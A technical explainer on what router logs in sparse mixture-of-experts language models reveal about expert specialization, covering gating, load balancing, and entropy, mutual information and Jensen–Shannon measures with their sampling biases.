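# What routing statistics in sparse mixture-of-experts models can and cannot show about what individual experts do

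## How a router assigns tokens to experts, and what can be recorded

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that runs only part of the network on each input. A language model processes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a conventional "dense" model, every token in a given layer passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, that selects a few of them for each token.

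Routing each token to only a few experts lets a model have many parameters while keeping the computation per token low. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion for each token. Later models are sparser. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 runs 8 of its 384 experts per token and GPT-OSS-120B runs 4 of 128.

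The router makes a discrete choice for every token, so anyone who can run the model can record the choices. Researchers then sort the tokens into categories, such as verbs, German text or mathematics, and compare which experts each category went to. If one expert receives far more mathematics than anything else, how well the data support calling it the mathematics expert depends first on what the router computes and what is recorded.

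### One layer, step by step

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the model represents it as a vector $x$, the hidden state. Earlier layers have already mixed information about the surrounding text into this vector. The router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_r$, with one row per expert, and in some models adds a learned constant:

$$s = W_r x + b_r$$

The router applies a single linear projection to a token's hidden state to get one score per expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this as the standard router in current open-weight models. Because the projection is linear, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) derive much of their account of specialization from this fact in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*.

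A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts in the layer, and the list $p_1, \dots, p_N$ is the soft routing distribution. The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the set $S$, and runs only those. It multiplies each selected expert's output by a gate weight $g_i$ and adds up the results:

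$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Finally, the layer adds $y$ to the incoming hidden state, so the experts' output modifies a vector that would pass through anyway.

In this invented example, a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives one token the scores in the second column below.

| Expert | Score | Soft probability | Selected | Gate weight, softmax before top-k | Gate weight, softmax after top-k |
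|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.61 | yes | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.03 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.22 | yes | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Experts 2 and 4 run. Experts 1 and 3 do no work on this token, and their outputs contribute nothing to $y$.

The last two columns differ because models compute the gate weights in different ways. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 experts per layer and 8 active, takes the softmax over all the experts and then keeps the 8 largest weights without rescaling them (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). In the example, these weights sum to 0.83. Mixtral, with 8 experts per layer and 2 active, selects the experts first and takes the softmax over only their scores, so the weights sum to 1. Some other models replace the softmax with a sigmoid and then normalize.

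Under Mixtral's rule, gate weights show only how the two selected experts compare with each other, not how close the others came to being selected. For example, a token with soft probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 and a token with 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 both get gate weights of one half for each selected expert.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models also have shared experts, which bypass the router and process every token. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) added them to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Their 16-billion-parameter model sends every token through 2 shared experts and 6 of 64 routed ones. A routing log has no entry for the shared experts, yet a model can depend heavily on them. When Dai and colleagues switched off the single shared expert in a smaller model and ran one more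 routed expert in its place, the loss on a standard text collection rose from 1.808 to 2.414. OLMoE has no shared experts, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that one made their model slightly worse. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model from Alibaba, has none either.

Nearly all mixture-of-experts models use load balancing, which affects every routing statistic. Without it, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts get more updates and improve, so the router favours them more. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without load balancing, the first layer sent all its tokens to a single expert. A second expert eventually received some of the tokens, while the rest stayed almost unused.

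The usual countermeasure is an extra term in the training loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give it for a model that selects one expert per token:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

In this formula, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average soft probability that the router gave expert $i$ in that batch. The paper sets the constant $\alpha$ to 0.01, which keeps the term small next to the main objective. With perfectly even routing, $f_i$ and $P_i$ both equal $1/N$, and the expression after $\alpha$ equals 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the expression equals $N$. Training can act only through $P_i$, because a count of discrete choices has no gradient. In effect, the term lowers the router's probabilities for experts that already receive many tokens.

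Balance over a whole batch still leaves room for preferences. In a layer with 64 experts and 8 active, even usage means that each expert receives 12.5% of tokens. Suppose mathematics makes up half the training text and one expert receives 20% of the mathematics tokens. That expert can still be perfectly balanced if it receives 5% of the other half. What balancing fixes is the average over the training mix, and a preference for one category then has to show up as a deficit somewhere else. (On a different collection of text even the average can be uneven. The overall usage measured on that collection is therefore a safer point of comparison than $1/N$ or $k/N$.)

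How much the load-balancing loss lets the router favor particular experts for a domain depends on which tokens the loss averages over. Large training runs split each batch across many processors, and most open-source frameworks compute the loss separately on each small slice, which holds a handful of sequences, often from one domain. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that the loss then pushes the router to spread the tokens in a page of code evenly over all the experts. They trained some models with the loss computed on each slice and others with each expert's token counts pooled over the whole batch, then compared how often each expert was active on code, mathematics and English literature. With the slice-level loss, all experts were active at nearly the same frequency, and none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With pooled counts, many experts exceeded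 0.2 on mathematics.

Pooling also improved the models' predictions, and Qiu and colleagues used a control experiment to trace that gain to the variety of the text. They computed the balancing counts on a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than one slice. This worked almost as well as full pooling, with an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.041 against 8.038, while the slice-level term gave 8.167. So a flat histogram may reflect how the developers trained the model, and it is weak evidence that the experts are interchangeable. Li notes that balanced overall usage also does not show that experts have divided up the knowledge in any useful way.

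A newer method, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), balances load without an extra loss. It adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k cut and adjusts the bias according to how loaded that expert has been. The bias affects only which experts are selected. In DeepSeek-V3, which uses the method, the gate weights still come from the scores without the bias (*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, 2026). In the four-expert example, a bias of 0.6 on expert 1 raises its score from 0.5 to 1.1, above expert 4's 1.0. The layer now runs experts 2 and 1, although expert 4 still has a higher soft probability than expert 1.

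### What to log

For each token at each layer, an analyst can save the soft routing distribution (all $N$ probabilities), the hard routing record (which $k$ experts ran), and the gate weights (the $k$ multipliers applied to those experts' outputs). For Mixtral, which has 32 layers, the soft distributions total 256 numbers per token and the hard records total 64 expert indices.

The soft distribution contains the most information of these, and in a plain top-k model the other two can be computed from it. With a selection bias, as the example with expert 1 shows, the soft distribution is not enough, and the analyst must also save either the hard record or the biases. The soft distribution cannot be recovered from the hard record alone, which does not distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

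The best record to analyse depends on the question. The hard record shows which experts ran. The soft distribution also covers experts that did not run, so soft probability can shift a great deal among those experts from one category to another without changing anything the model computes. Gate weights come closest to describing an expert's share in the output, but a weight of 0.73 does not mean that the expert contributed 73% of the output, because the vectors $E_2(x)$ and $E_4(x)$ can differ in length.

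Researchers usually turn the hard record of which experts ran into frequencies, in one of two ways. The first divides the number of times an expert ran by the number of tokens, so the frequencies sum to $k$ and even usage is $k/N$. The second, used by Wang and colleagues, divides by the number of tokens times $k$, so the frequencies sum to 1 and even usage is $1/N$. For Mixtral, even usage is 25% by the first method and 12.5% by the second. Published histograms of Mixtral include both even-usage lines, so a reader who compares bar heights across papers without checking the denominator can be wrong by a factor of two.

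In some implementations, a log of the router's choices can list expert runs that never happened. Each expert in the Switch Transformer processes at most a fixed number of tokens per batch, and any surplus tokens go on to the next layer unprocessed. Fedus and colleagues report that this typically affected less than 1% of tokens, and OLMoE drops no tokens. In some other models, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, instead of each token getting a fixed number of experts, which guarantees that all experts are used equally.

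Recording whether each token came from the prompt or the model's output is also useful. Wang and colleagues found pairs of texts with nearly identical expert usage in the prompt but quite different usage during generation.

### Why the log keeps layers apart

Every layer has its own router and its own experts. Dai and colleagues index the router's vector for each expert by both expert and layer, and each vector is learned separately. Expert 3 in layer 1 and expert 3 in layer 5 are therefore unrelated despite sharing a number. Mixtral, for example, has 256 separate experts, 8 in each of its 32 layers.

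The numbers that label experts are arbitrary. Swapping experts 3 and 7 within a layer, along with their rows in the router's matrix, doesn't change what the model computes. Summing the counts for "expert 3" across layers is therefore meaningless, and it can hide real differences in routing. If expert 3 receives 20% of German tokens in one layer and 5% in another, its average is 12.5%, which is the share every expert would receive under uniform routing in a model like OLMoE. Expert numbers also don't correspond between separately trained models.

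Layer numbers need care. Many papers count from zero, so Mixtral's last layer is layer 31. The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE has an ordinary dense network in its first layer, so that layer has no routing to record.

### The first histograms

The practice of plotting experts against domains comes largely from two papers published in 2024. In January of that year, Jiang and colleagues ran Mixtral on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source, and plotted how often the router selected each expert in layers 0, 15 and 31. They had expected to find experts for subjects such as biology or philosophy, but found no obvious pattern. Expert use was very similar for physics and mathematics papers in LaTeX, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of synthetic mathematics exercises, which differed marginally.

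The patterns they noticed seemed more related to syntax. The word "self" and indentation in Python code often went through the same expert. Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than chance. At layer 15, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert in 24% to 28% of cases, depending on the source, compared with 12.5% for random assignment. *OpenMoE* (2024), a study of another early open model, likewise found little specialization by domain and a strong tendency for particular tokens to go to a few fixed experts.

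In September 2024 Muennighoff and colleagues gave the measure a formula. For expert $E_i$ and domain $D$,

$$\text{domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i, D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ counts the domain's tokens and $N_{E_i,D}$ counts those for which the expert was among the selected $k$. Many of OLMoE's experts lay well above or below the 12.5% line on specialized text. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from scientific papers. On a general web crawl, usage was much more even. They plotted Mixtral by the same formula, and its bars stayed close to the 25% line in every layer and domain they examined.

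It is still unclear why the two models differ. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that Mistral AI built Mixtral by copying one trained dense network into every expert, which would have made the experts identical at the start. Wang and colleagues also think this likely. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing domain patterns in models of that generation at least partly to slice-level balancing. Mixtral also has fewer, larger experts than OLMoE (8 per layer rather than 64), and Dai and colleagues had argued that when a model has few experts, each must cover very mixed material. Because the models differ in all these ways, the histograms cannot show which difference is the cause. Comparisons of this kind have since become common in developers' technical reports, including DeepSeek-V3's.

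### Three claims in one word

"Specialization" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a histogram bears directly on one of them.

1. Preference: the router sends a category to this expert more than it sends other categories there.
2. Computation: the expert does something to tokens of that category that other experts would not do.
3. Need: the model handles the category worse without this expert.

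Suppose two experts in a layer have identical weights, and the router sends all mathematics tokens to one and all other tokens to the other. The routing preference is as strong as possible, but both experts compute the same function, so swapping them while keeping the gate weights the same would not change the model's output. Now suppose an expert receives 12.5% of the tokens in every category but applies a correction to mathematics tokens that no other expert can supply. Its routing histogram is flat, but removing it would hurt the model's performance on mathematics.

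The OLMoE paper mixes these meanings. Its formula measures preference, but the paper takes the near-100% expert for scientific papers as a sign that there is little redundancy in what the experts know. That is a claim about computation, and the identical pair of experts above would produce the same bar. The paper also says that an expert with a score of 0% for a domain "can be removed from the model without affecting performance in that domain." This is a claim about need, and the routing record supports it, because an expert that never runs adds nothing to the output. The claim holds only for the text sampled, and in a model like OLMoE the removed expert's score must stay in the softmax, since the other experts' gate weights would otherwise shift. An expert's complete absence from the hard record can therefore show that the model does not need it for some text, but even frequent selection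 cannot show that the model does need it.

Even the argument from absence is weaker when the category is a kind of word rather than a kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues extend the argument to single vocabulary items, but an expert that never runs on verbs may still run on the nouns before them. Attention in later layers then carries the expert's output to the verb, so removing the expert everywhere could change what the model predicts at the verb.

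Dai and colleagues defined a specialized expert differently, as one with "non-overlapping and focused knowledge." Counting tokens could not test that, so they masked the experts that the router ranked highest for each token and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose more in their model than in a comparison model with larger experts, which they interpreted as a sign of less redundancy. However, they tested the text as a whole, not any particular category.

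## Computing entropy, mutual information and Jensen–Shannon distance

A reader can judge a histogram of one layer and a few categories by eye, but histograms for a model with dozens of layers and a hundred experts in each have thousands of bars. Researchers therefore summarize them, most often with entropy, mutual information and Jensen–Shannon distance. All three come from the same table of categories by experts, and they measure routing preference, not what the experts compute or whether the model depends on them.

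Suppose a layer has four experts, a text has equally many nouns and verbs, and the router divides them as follows.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Verbs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Let $P_c(e)$ be the share of category $c$'s routing that goes to expert $e$, and let $w_c$ be the category's share of all tokens, which is 0.5 for each category here. The bottom row shows the overall usage, $M(e) = \sum_c w_c P_c(e)$. It is uniform across experts, as a load-balancing loss would encourage.

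### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a category's tokens spread over the experts:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{e=1}^{N} P(e) \ln P(e)$$

Entropy is 0 when one expert receives every token and $\ln N$ when all $N$ experts receive equal shares. For four experts, $\ln N$ is 1.386 nats. The nouns have an entropy of 1.280 nats. Raising $e$ to that power gives 3.6, so the nouns are spread about as widely as if they were split equally among 3.6 experts.

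The verbs also have an entropy of 1.280, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which expert has which share. The two entropies would also be equal if nouns and verbs had identical routing, so comparing them cannot show that expert 1 receives four times as many nouns as verbs.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit when studying Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Entropy was highest for English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, and lowest for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali. They could not tell from low entropy whether a language had experts to itself or shared a few experts with other languages, so they treated entropy as a supplementary signal.

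In papers, "routing entropy" can also mean the entropy of a single token's soft routing distribution, averaged over tokens. This average measures how evenly the router spreads each token's probability across experts. If every noun had the soft probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the average token entropy would be 1.280. If the router instead sent 40% of nouns to expert 1 with certainty, 30% to expert 2 with certainty, and so on, the average token entropy would be 0. The entropy of the nouns as a category would be 1.280 in both cases.

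### Mutual information

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the category:

$$I(E;C) = \sum_c \sum_e w_c P_c(e) \ln \frac{P_c(e)}{M(e)}$$

The fraction compares a category's use of an expert with everyone's use of it. If every category uses every expert at the overall rate, all the logarithms are 0 and so is the MI. Splitting the logarithm gives a form that is easier to compute:

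$$I(E;C) = H(M) - \sum_c w_c H(P_c)$$

MI is therefore the entropy of overall usage minus the average entropy within categories, which in the example is 1.386 − 1.280 = 0.106 nats. If the verbs had the same distribution as the nouns, the overall entropy would also be 1.280 and the MI would be 0. The category entropies are the same in both cases, so the difference in MI comes entirely from the entropy of overall usage.

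MI cannot exceed the uncertainty about the category before the expert is known. For two equally common categories that is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, so 0.106 is 15% of the maximum. Knowing the expert still raises the accuracy of the best guess about a token's category from 50% to an average of 70%. The best guess is "noun" for experts 1 and 2 and "verb" for experts 3 and 4, which is right for 80% of the tokens at experts 1 and 4 and for 60% at experts 2 and 3.

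Both numbers depend on how common the categories are. If nouns made up 90% of the tokens and the routing of each category stayed the same, MI would fall to 0.040 nats. The best guess at every expert would be "noun", so knowing the expert would not improve on the 90% accuracy of always guessing "noun". Researchers who compare MI across datasets should therefore first check that the category proportions match.

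### Which record fills the table

The shares in the table could come from soft probabilities or from hard records, and the choice can change the result by a factor of several. Suppose every noun in the text has the soft probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and every verb has the reverse. Averaging these distributions within each category gives the table above and an MI of 0.106. But a router that runs only the top-scoring expert sends every noun to expert 1 and every verb to expert 4, so knowing the expert is enough to identify the category.

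| What the analyst records | Nouns go to | Verbs go to | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft probabilities | all four, unevenly | all four, in reverse | 0.106 |
| Top-1 selections | expert 1 | expert 4 | 0.693 |
| Top-2 selections | experts 1 and 2 | experts 3 and 4 | 0.693 |
| Top-3 selections | experts 1, 2 and 3 | experts 2, 3 and 4 | 0.231 |

The top-2 and top-3 rows use frequencies that sum to 1, so the MI is for one expert picked at random from the $k$ selected for a token. In the top-3 case, the full set of selected experts still identifies every token's category, but the MI is only 0.231 because experts 2 and 3 process tokens from both categories.

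Soft probabilities can also give a higher MI than hard assignments. If the router gives every noun the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and every verb (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the soft MI is 0.052, but top-1 routing sends every token to expert 1, so the hard MI is 0. The categories differ only in the probabilities of experts that never run. If the router is certain about every token, the soft and hard MI are equal.

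The soft figure is the value one would get if the model drew an expert at random from each token's soft distribution, which top-k models do not do. Chen and colleagues counted hard top-k selections, while Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) used soft distributions in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. The two studies' values are therefore not on a common scale.

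### Jensen–Shannon distance

Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two routing distributions are. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_e P(e) \ln \frac{P(e)}{R(e)}$, which is 0 when $P$ and $R$ are identical and infinite when $P$ uses an expert that $R$ never uses. To avoid infinite values, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, $A = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

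$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, A)$$

The divergence ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, and equals $\ln 2$ when the two categories share no experts. The distance is the square root of the divergence. Taking the root makes it a metric, so the distance from nouns to verbs can never exceed the distance from nouns to adjectives plus the distance from adjectives to verbs. For nouns and verbs, the divergence is 0.106 and the distance is 0.326.

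The divergence has the same value as the MI, and this is no accident. MI can be rearranged by taking each category's weight outside the inner sum:

$$I(E;C) = \sum_c w_c \left[ \sum_e P_c(e) \ln \frac{P_c(e)}{M(e)} \right] = \sum_c w_c \, \text{KL}(P_c \,\|\, M)$$

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence generalized to any number of distributions with any weights. With two categories of equal size, $M$ is the midpoint $A$ and the expression is the ordinary two-way divergence. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces both the name and the generalized form to work by Lin that began in 1991, and an equivalent quantity to Sibson in 1969.

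For two equally common categories, the distance is the square root of the MI, so reporting both adds nothing. With more categories, pairwise distances do add detail, because they show how differently the router treats each pair. They are still not an independent test, although Gopinath and colleagues present theirs as "additional evidence" alongside MI. Both measures are computed from the same counts, so any sampling accident or confounding factor that raises the MI raises the distances too.

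The two measures can diverge when one category is more common than the other, because the ordinary distance gives both equal weight. In the text with 90% nouns, MI is 0.040 and the distance stays at 0.326. The distance is better suited to measuring how differently the router treats two categories, and MI to measuring how informative the expert is about tokens in that text.

Chen and colleagues used the divergence to compare how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes text in 13 languages. They ran the model on a reading test with the same 900 items in each language, counted how often the last layer selected each expert, and defined similarity as 1 minus the divergence. Related languages such as Russian and Ukrainian had more similar routing than unrelated ones. In separate comparisons across layers, routing was most similar between languages in the middle layers. Because the items were translations of one another,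 differences in subject matter cannot explain the pattern.

The scale of these similarities is less certain. In the paper's formula, a language's expert frequencies sum to $k$, not 1. Putting them into the divergence formula unchanged multiplies the result by $k$, which can make "1 minus the divergence" negative. The paper's entropy formula does divide by $k$, and the code for the similarities may too. The ranking of language pairs within a layer is the same either way.

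### Three equal categories

With three categories, a paper may report one MI value and three pairwise distances. A simple approximation relates the MI to the distances when the categories are equally common and their routing differs only slightly.

Write each category's distribution as the overall usage plus a small deviation, $P_i = M + \delta_i$. The deviations sum to zero, because $M$ is the average of the three distributions. For small deviations, expanding the logarithm gives

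$$\text{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_e \frac{\delta_i(e)^2}{M(e)} = \frac{1}{2} \|\delta_i\|^2$$

where $\|\delta\|^2$ is shorthand for the sum of squared deviations, each divided by the expert's overall usage. MI is the average of these divergences over the three categories:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{6} \left( \|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2 + \|\delta_3\|^2 \right)$$

For a pair of categories $i$ and $j$, each distribution lies half of $\delta_i - \delta_j$ away from their midpoint. Halving a deviation divides its square by 4, so the pairwise divergence is about $\frac{1}{8}\|\delta_i - \delta_j\|^2$. When the three squared differences are multiplied out, the cross terms combine with the condition that the deviations sum to zero, and the total is $3(\|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2 + \|\delta_3\|^2)$. The pairwise divergences therefore sum to about $\frac{3}{8}$ of the squared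 deviations, and MI is $\frac{1}{6}$ of them. Dividing one by the other gives

$$I \approx \frac{4}{9} \left( \text{JSD}_{12} + \text{JSD}_{13} + \text{JSD}_{23} \right)$$

For $m$ equal categories the factor is $4/m^2$, which is 1 for two categories, as it should be.

We can test the rule by adding adjectives to the example, as many as there are nouns, with the router spreading them evenly over the four experts. The noun–verb divergence is 0.1064, and adjectives have a divergence of 0.0279 from both nouns and verbs. Four ninths of the sum, 0.1622, is 0.0721, which is close to the exact MI of 0.0710. The approximation gets worse as the differences in routing between categories grow. If the three categories shared no experts, the correct factor would be 0.53 instead of four ninths (0.44).

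A reader can use this to check a paper that reports MI and distances for three equal categories, by squaring the distances, adding them and multiplying the sum by four ninths. If the distances are small and the result is far from the reported MI, the numbers probably come from different layers, tokens or logarithm bases.

### Units and normalization

Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms changes the unit from nats to bits and divides every entropy, MI and divergence by 0.693. The noun–verb MI becomes 0.154 bits. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so it rises from 0.326 to 0.392. Distances and MI values can be compared across papers only if each paper states the base.

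Dividing the MI by a maximum removes the unit, but several maximums are possible. Dividing by the entropy of the categories (0.693) gives 15%, the fraction of the uncertainty about the category that knowing the expert removes. Dividing by the entropy of the experts (1.386) gives 8%, the fraction of the variation in routing associated with the category. "Normalized mutual information" often means dividing by the average of the two entropies, which here gives 10%. Dividing by the category entropy is the easiest to interpret when the question is how well routing separates given categories, and it keeps the denominator the same across models with different numbers of experts.

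These percentages are not shares of tokens. In the example, an MI at 15% of its maximum corresponds to a guessing accuracy of 70%, and it doesn't mean that the router routes 15% of tokens by category.

### Why small samples inflate MI

The usual estimate of MI, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed shares straight into the formula. On average it is too high whenever the true association is weak. If a router's choices don't depend on grammar, a sample of nouns and a sample of verbs will still differ slightly in their expert counts. The estimate then comes out above zero, and since MI can't be negative, no other sample gives an estimate below zero to balance it. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains the bias this way.

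The size of the bias follows from the behaviour of entropy. Suppose an outcome has true probability $p$, and its observed share in $n$ independent observations is $p + \delta$. The error $\delta$ averages zero, and its square averages $p(1-p)/n$. Expanding the entropy formula for small errors leaves a term $-\delta^2 / 2p$ for each outcome, which averages $-(1-p)/2n$. Summed over $K$ possible outcomes, the expected error is

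$$-\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

Plug-in entropy is too low, and more so when there are more possible outcomes. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives the full derivation.

MI can be written as the entropy of the experts plus the entropy of the categories minus the entropy of the two jointly. With $N$ experts and $m$ categories, the joint table has $mN$ cells, so its entropy has the largest downward error, and subtracting it pushes MI up. Combining the three errors gives an upward bias of about

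$$\frac{(m-1)(N-1)}{2n}$$

a result that *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) states as a theorem. For nouns and verbs over four experts, 1,000 observations give a bias of only 0.0015 nats. For ten categories over 64 experts, the same 1,000 observations give 0.28 nats, more than twice the MI in the noun–verb example, even if the router pays no attention to the categories. About 28,000 observations are needed to bring that below 0.01.

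The bias also inflates MI more in models with more experts. On the same text and categories, a model with 64 experts per layer, like OLMoE, has nine times the bias of one with 8, like Mixtral, so part of any gap in MI between them may come from sampling error. Comparisons between layers of one model are safer because the bias is about the same in each layer.

The Miller–Madow correction accounts for the expected bias by adding $(K-1)/2n$ to each of the three entropies before they are combined. $K$ counts only outcomes that occur in the data, as in *minet*, a software package for inferring gene networks. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) also replaces $(m-1)(N-1)$ with the effective degrees of freedom when some combinations are missing from the data. If a router never sends nouns to half of the experts, many combinations will be missing however large the sample is, and using $(m-1)(N-1)$ would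 subtract too much.

The correction works only when there are many observations per cell. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to both well-filled and sparse tables. In the well-filled tables, the correction changed the estimate by 0.11 bits on average, less than the variation between training runs. In the sparse tables, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average and produced estimates as low as −3.2 bits. MI cannot be negative, so an analyst can at least tell that such an estimate is wrong. Other corrections in the same comparison failed on sparse data without any such sign.

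The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but tokens in the same document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from 50 documents carry less information than 100,000 independent tokens, and the true bias is larger than the formula's estimate. Shuffling the category labels of whole documents or sentences gives an estimate of the bias that doesn't rely on independent tokens. The formula is also meant for counts, and averages of soft probabilities usually vary less than counts from sample to sample. If every noun had identical soft probabilities, their average would have no sampling error. Subtracting the full correction from a soft MI can therefore remove real association.

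### What each expert contributes

MI is a single total for a layer, and it doesn't identify any expert. A claim that a particular expert prefers nouns needs the total broken down. Let $Q_e(c) = w_c P_c(e) / M(e)$ be the share of expert $e$'s tokens that belong to category $c$. Then

$$I(E;C) = \sum_e M(e) \, D_e, \qquad D_e = \sum_c Q_e(c) \ln \frac{Q_e(c)}{w_c}$$

$D_e$ measures how much the mix of tokens at expert $e$ differs from the mix in the whole text. It is never negative. Multiplying $D_e$ by the expert's share of all routing gives that expert's contribution to the total.

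| Expert | Share of routing | Nouns among its tokens | $D_e$ | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.193 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.193 | 0.048 |

Experts 1 and 4 account for 90% of the MI. Expert 4 contributes as much as expert 1 because it receives few nouns, so identifying which category an expert prefers requires the percentages in the third column as well as its contribution.

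An expert's contribution also depends on both how skewed its mix of categories is and how much of the routing it handles. An expert that receives only nouns but handles just 1% of the routing would contribute 0.007 nats, close to the 0.005 from expert 2, whose mix is 60 to 40. Ranking experts by $D_e$ instead highlights rarely used experts that receive mostly one category, but it also highlights experts that are skewed only by chance. If routing is independent of category, $D_e$ still averages about $(m-1)/(2n_e)$ for an expert with few of the observations, where $n_e$ is the number it received. With two categories and 20 observations, that is 0.025 nats, more than the $D_e$ from expert 2's real preference. Reporting $M(e)$, $D_e$ and $n_e$ together lets readers distinguish these cases.

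Some analysts use the drop in entropy, $H(C) - H(C \mid e)$, in place of $D_e$. It also averages to the MI, and it equals $D_e$ when the categories are equally common. Otherwise it can mislead. Suppose a text is 90% nouns and 10% verbs, and one expert's tokens are half nouns and half verbs. The expert receives verbs at five times their overall rate, and $D_e$ is 0.511. But the drop in entropy is −0.368, because the expert's tokens are more evenly split between the two categories than the text as a whole.

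Another way to score an expert is to compute the MI between the category and whether that expert ran. This suits models with $k$ above 1 because it needs no division by $k$. In a top-1 model with the shares in the example, the scores are 0.063 for experts 1 and 4 and 0.007 for experts 2 and 3. They add up to 0.140, more than the layer's 0.106, because one expert's absence partly reveals another's presence. The scores can therefore be used to rank experts, but not as shares of a total.

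Chen and colleagues set a threshold instead. For each of ten languages, they took the 15 experts used most in a layer. They then divided an expert's frequency for one language by the sum of its frequencies for all ten, and called the expert "language-exclusive" if the result exceeded 0.4. An even share would be 0.1, so such an expert is used disproportionately for one language, but up to 60% of its use, with languages weighted equally, can come from the other nine.

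### Two routers with nearly the same score

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared router designs in small models with 256 experts in each of four layers. Some models used a standard linear router. Others scored each expert by the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and a learned vector for that expert, so the lengths of the vectors did not matter. They trained each kind of model three times on Wikipedia text, using the same training recipe apart from the router.

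For each pair of experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tokens each processed. The average was 0.808 for the cosine router and 0.805 for the linear one, with spreads across runs of 0.001 and 0.004 respectively. Normalized MI between tokens and experts was also nearly the same, at 0.515 and 0.512. Three language models rated how well each expert's most characteristic tokens belonged together, and their ratings showed no significant overall difference between the routers. They conclude that the training recipe, not the type of router, determines how specialized the experts become. The similar results for the two routers support the claim about router type. The evidence for the effect of the training recipe comes from a separate comparison, in which starting training with two active experts per token instead of one made the tokens at each expert less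 alike in meaning, by about the same amount for both routers.

The figure of 0.808 measures how different two experts' vocabularies are, so it can't be compared with the 0.106 for nouns and verbs, which measures how differently the router treats two categories. The paper doesn't give a logarithm base, but 0.808 can't be a divergence in nats, because the maximum would be 0.693. If it is a divergence in bits, it is 81% of the maximum. If it is a distance in nats, which can't exceed 0.833, the corresponding divergence is about 94% of the maximum. Sampling error probably raises the figure, because a vocabulary of 32,000 and 256 experts make a table of 8.2 million cells per layer, most of which will hold few tokens or none. These problems affect both routers in much the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either value.

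Routers can also tie on these measures and still behave differently. The average entropy of a single token's soft distribution, as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.865 with the cosine router and 0.705 with the linear one, so the linear router's distributions were considerably more concentrated. Divergence and MI also don't measure which words share an expert. If the counts match, a model that sends month names to the same expert as other dates can have the same scores as one that groups them with past-tense verbs.

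## Testing whether a routing preference exceeds chance

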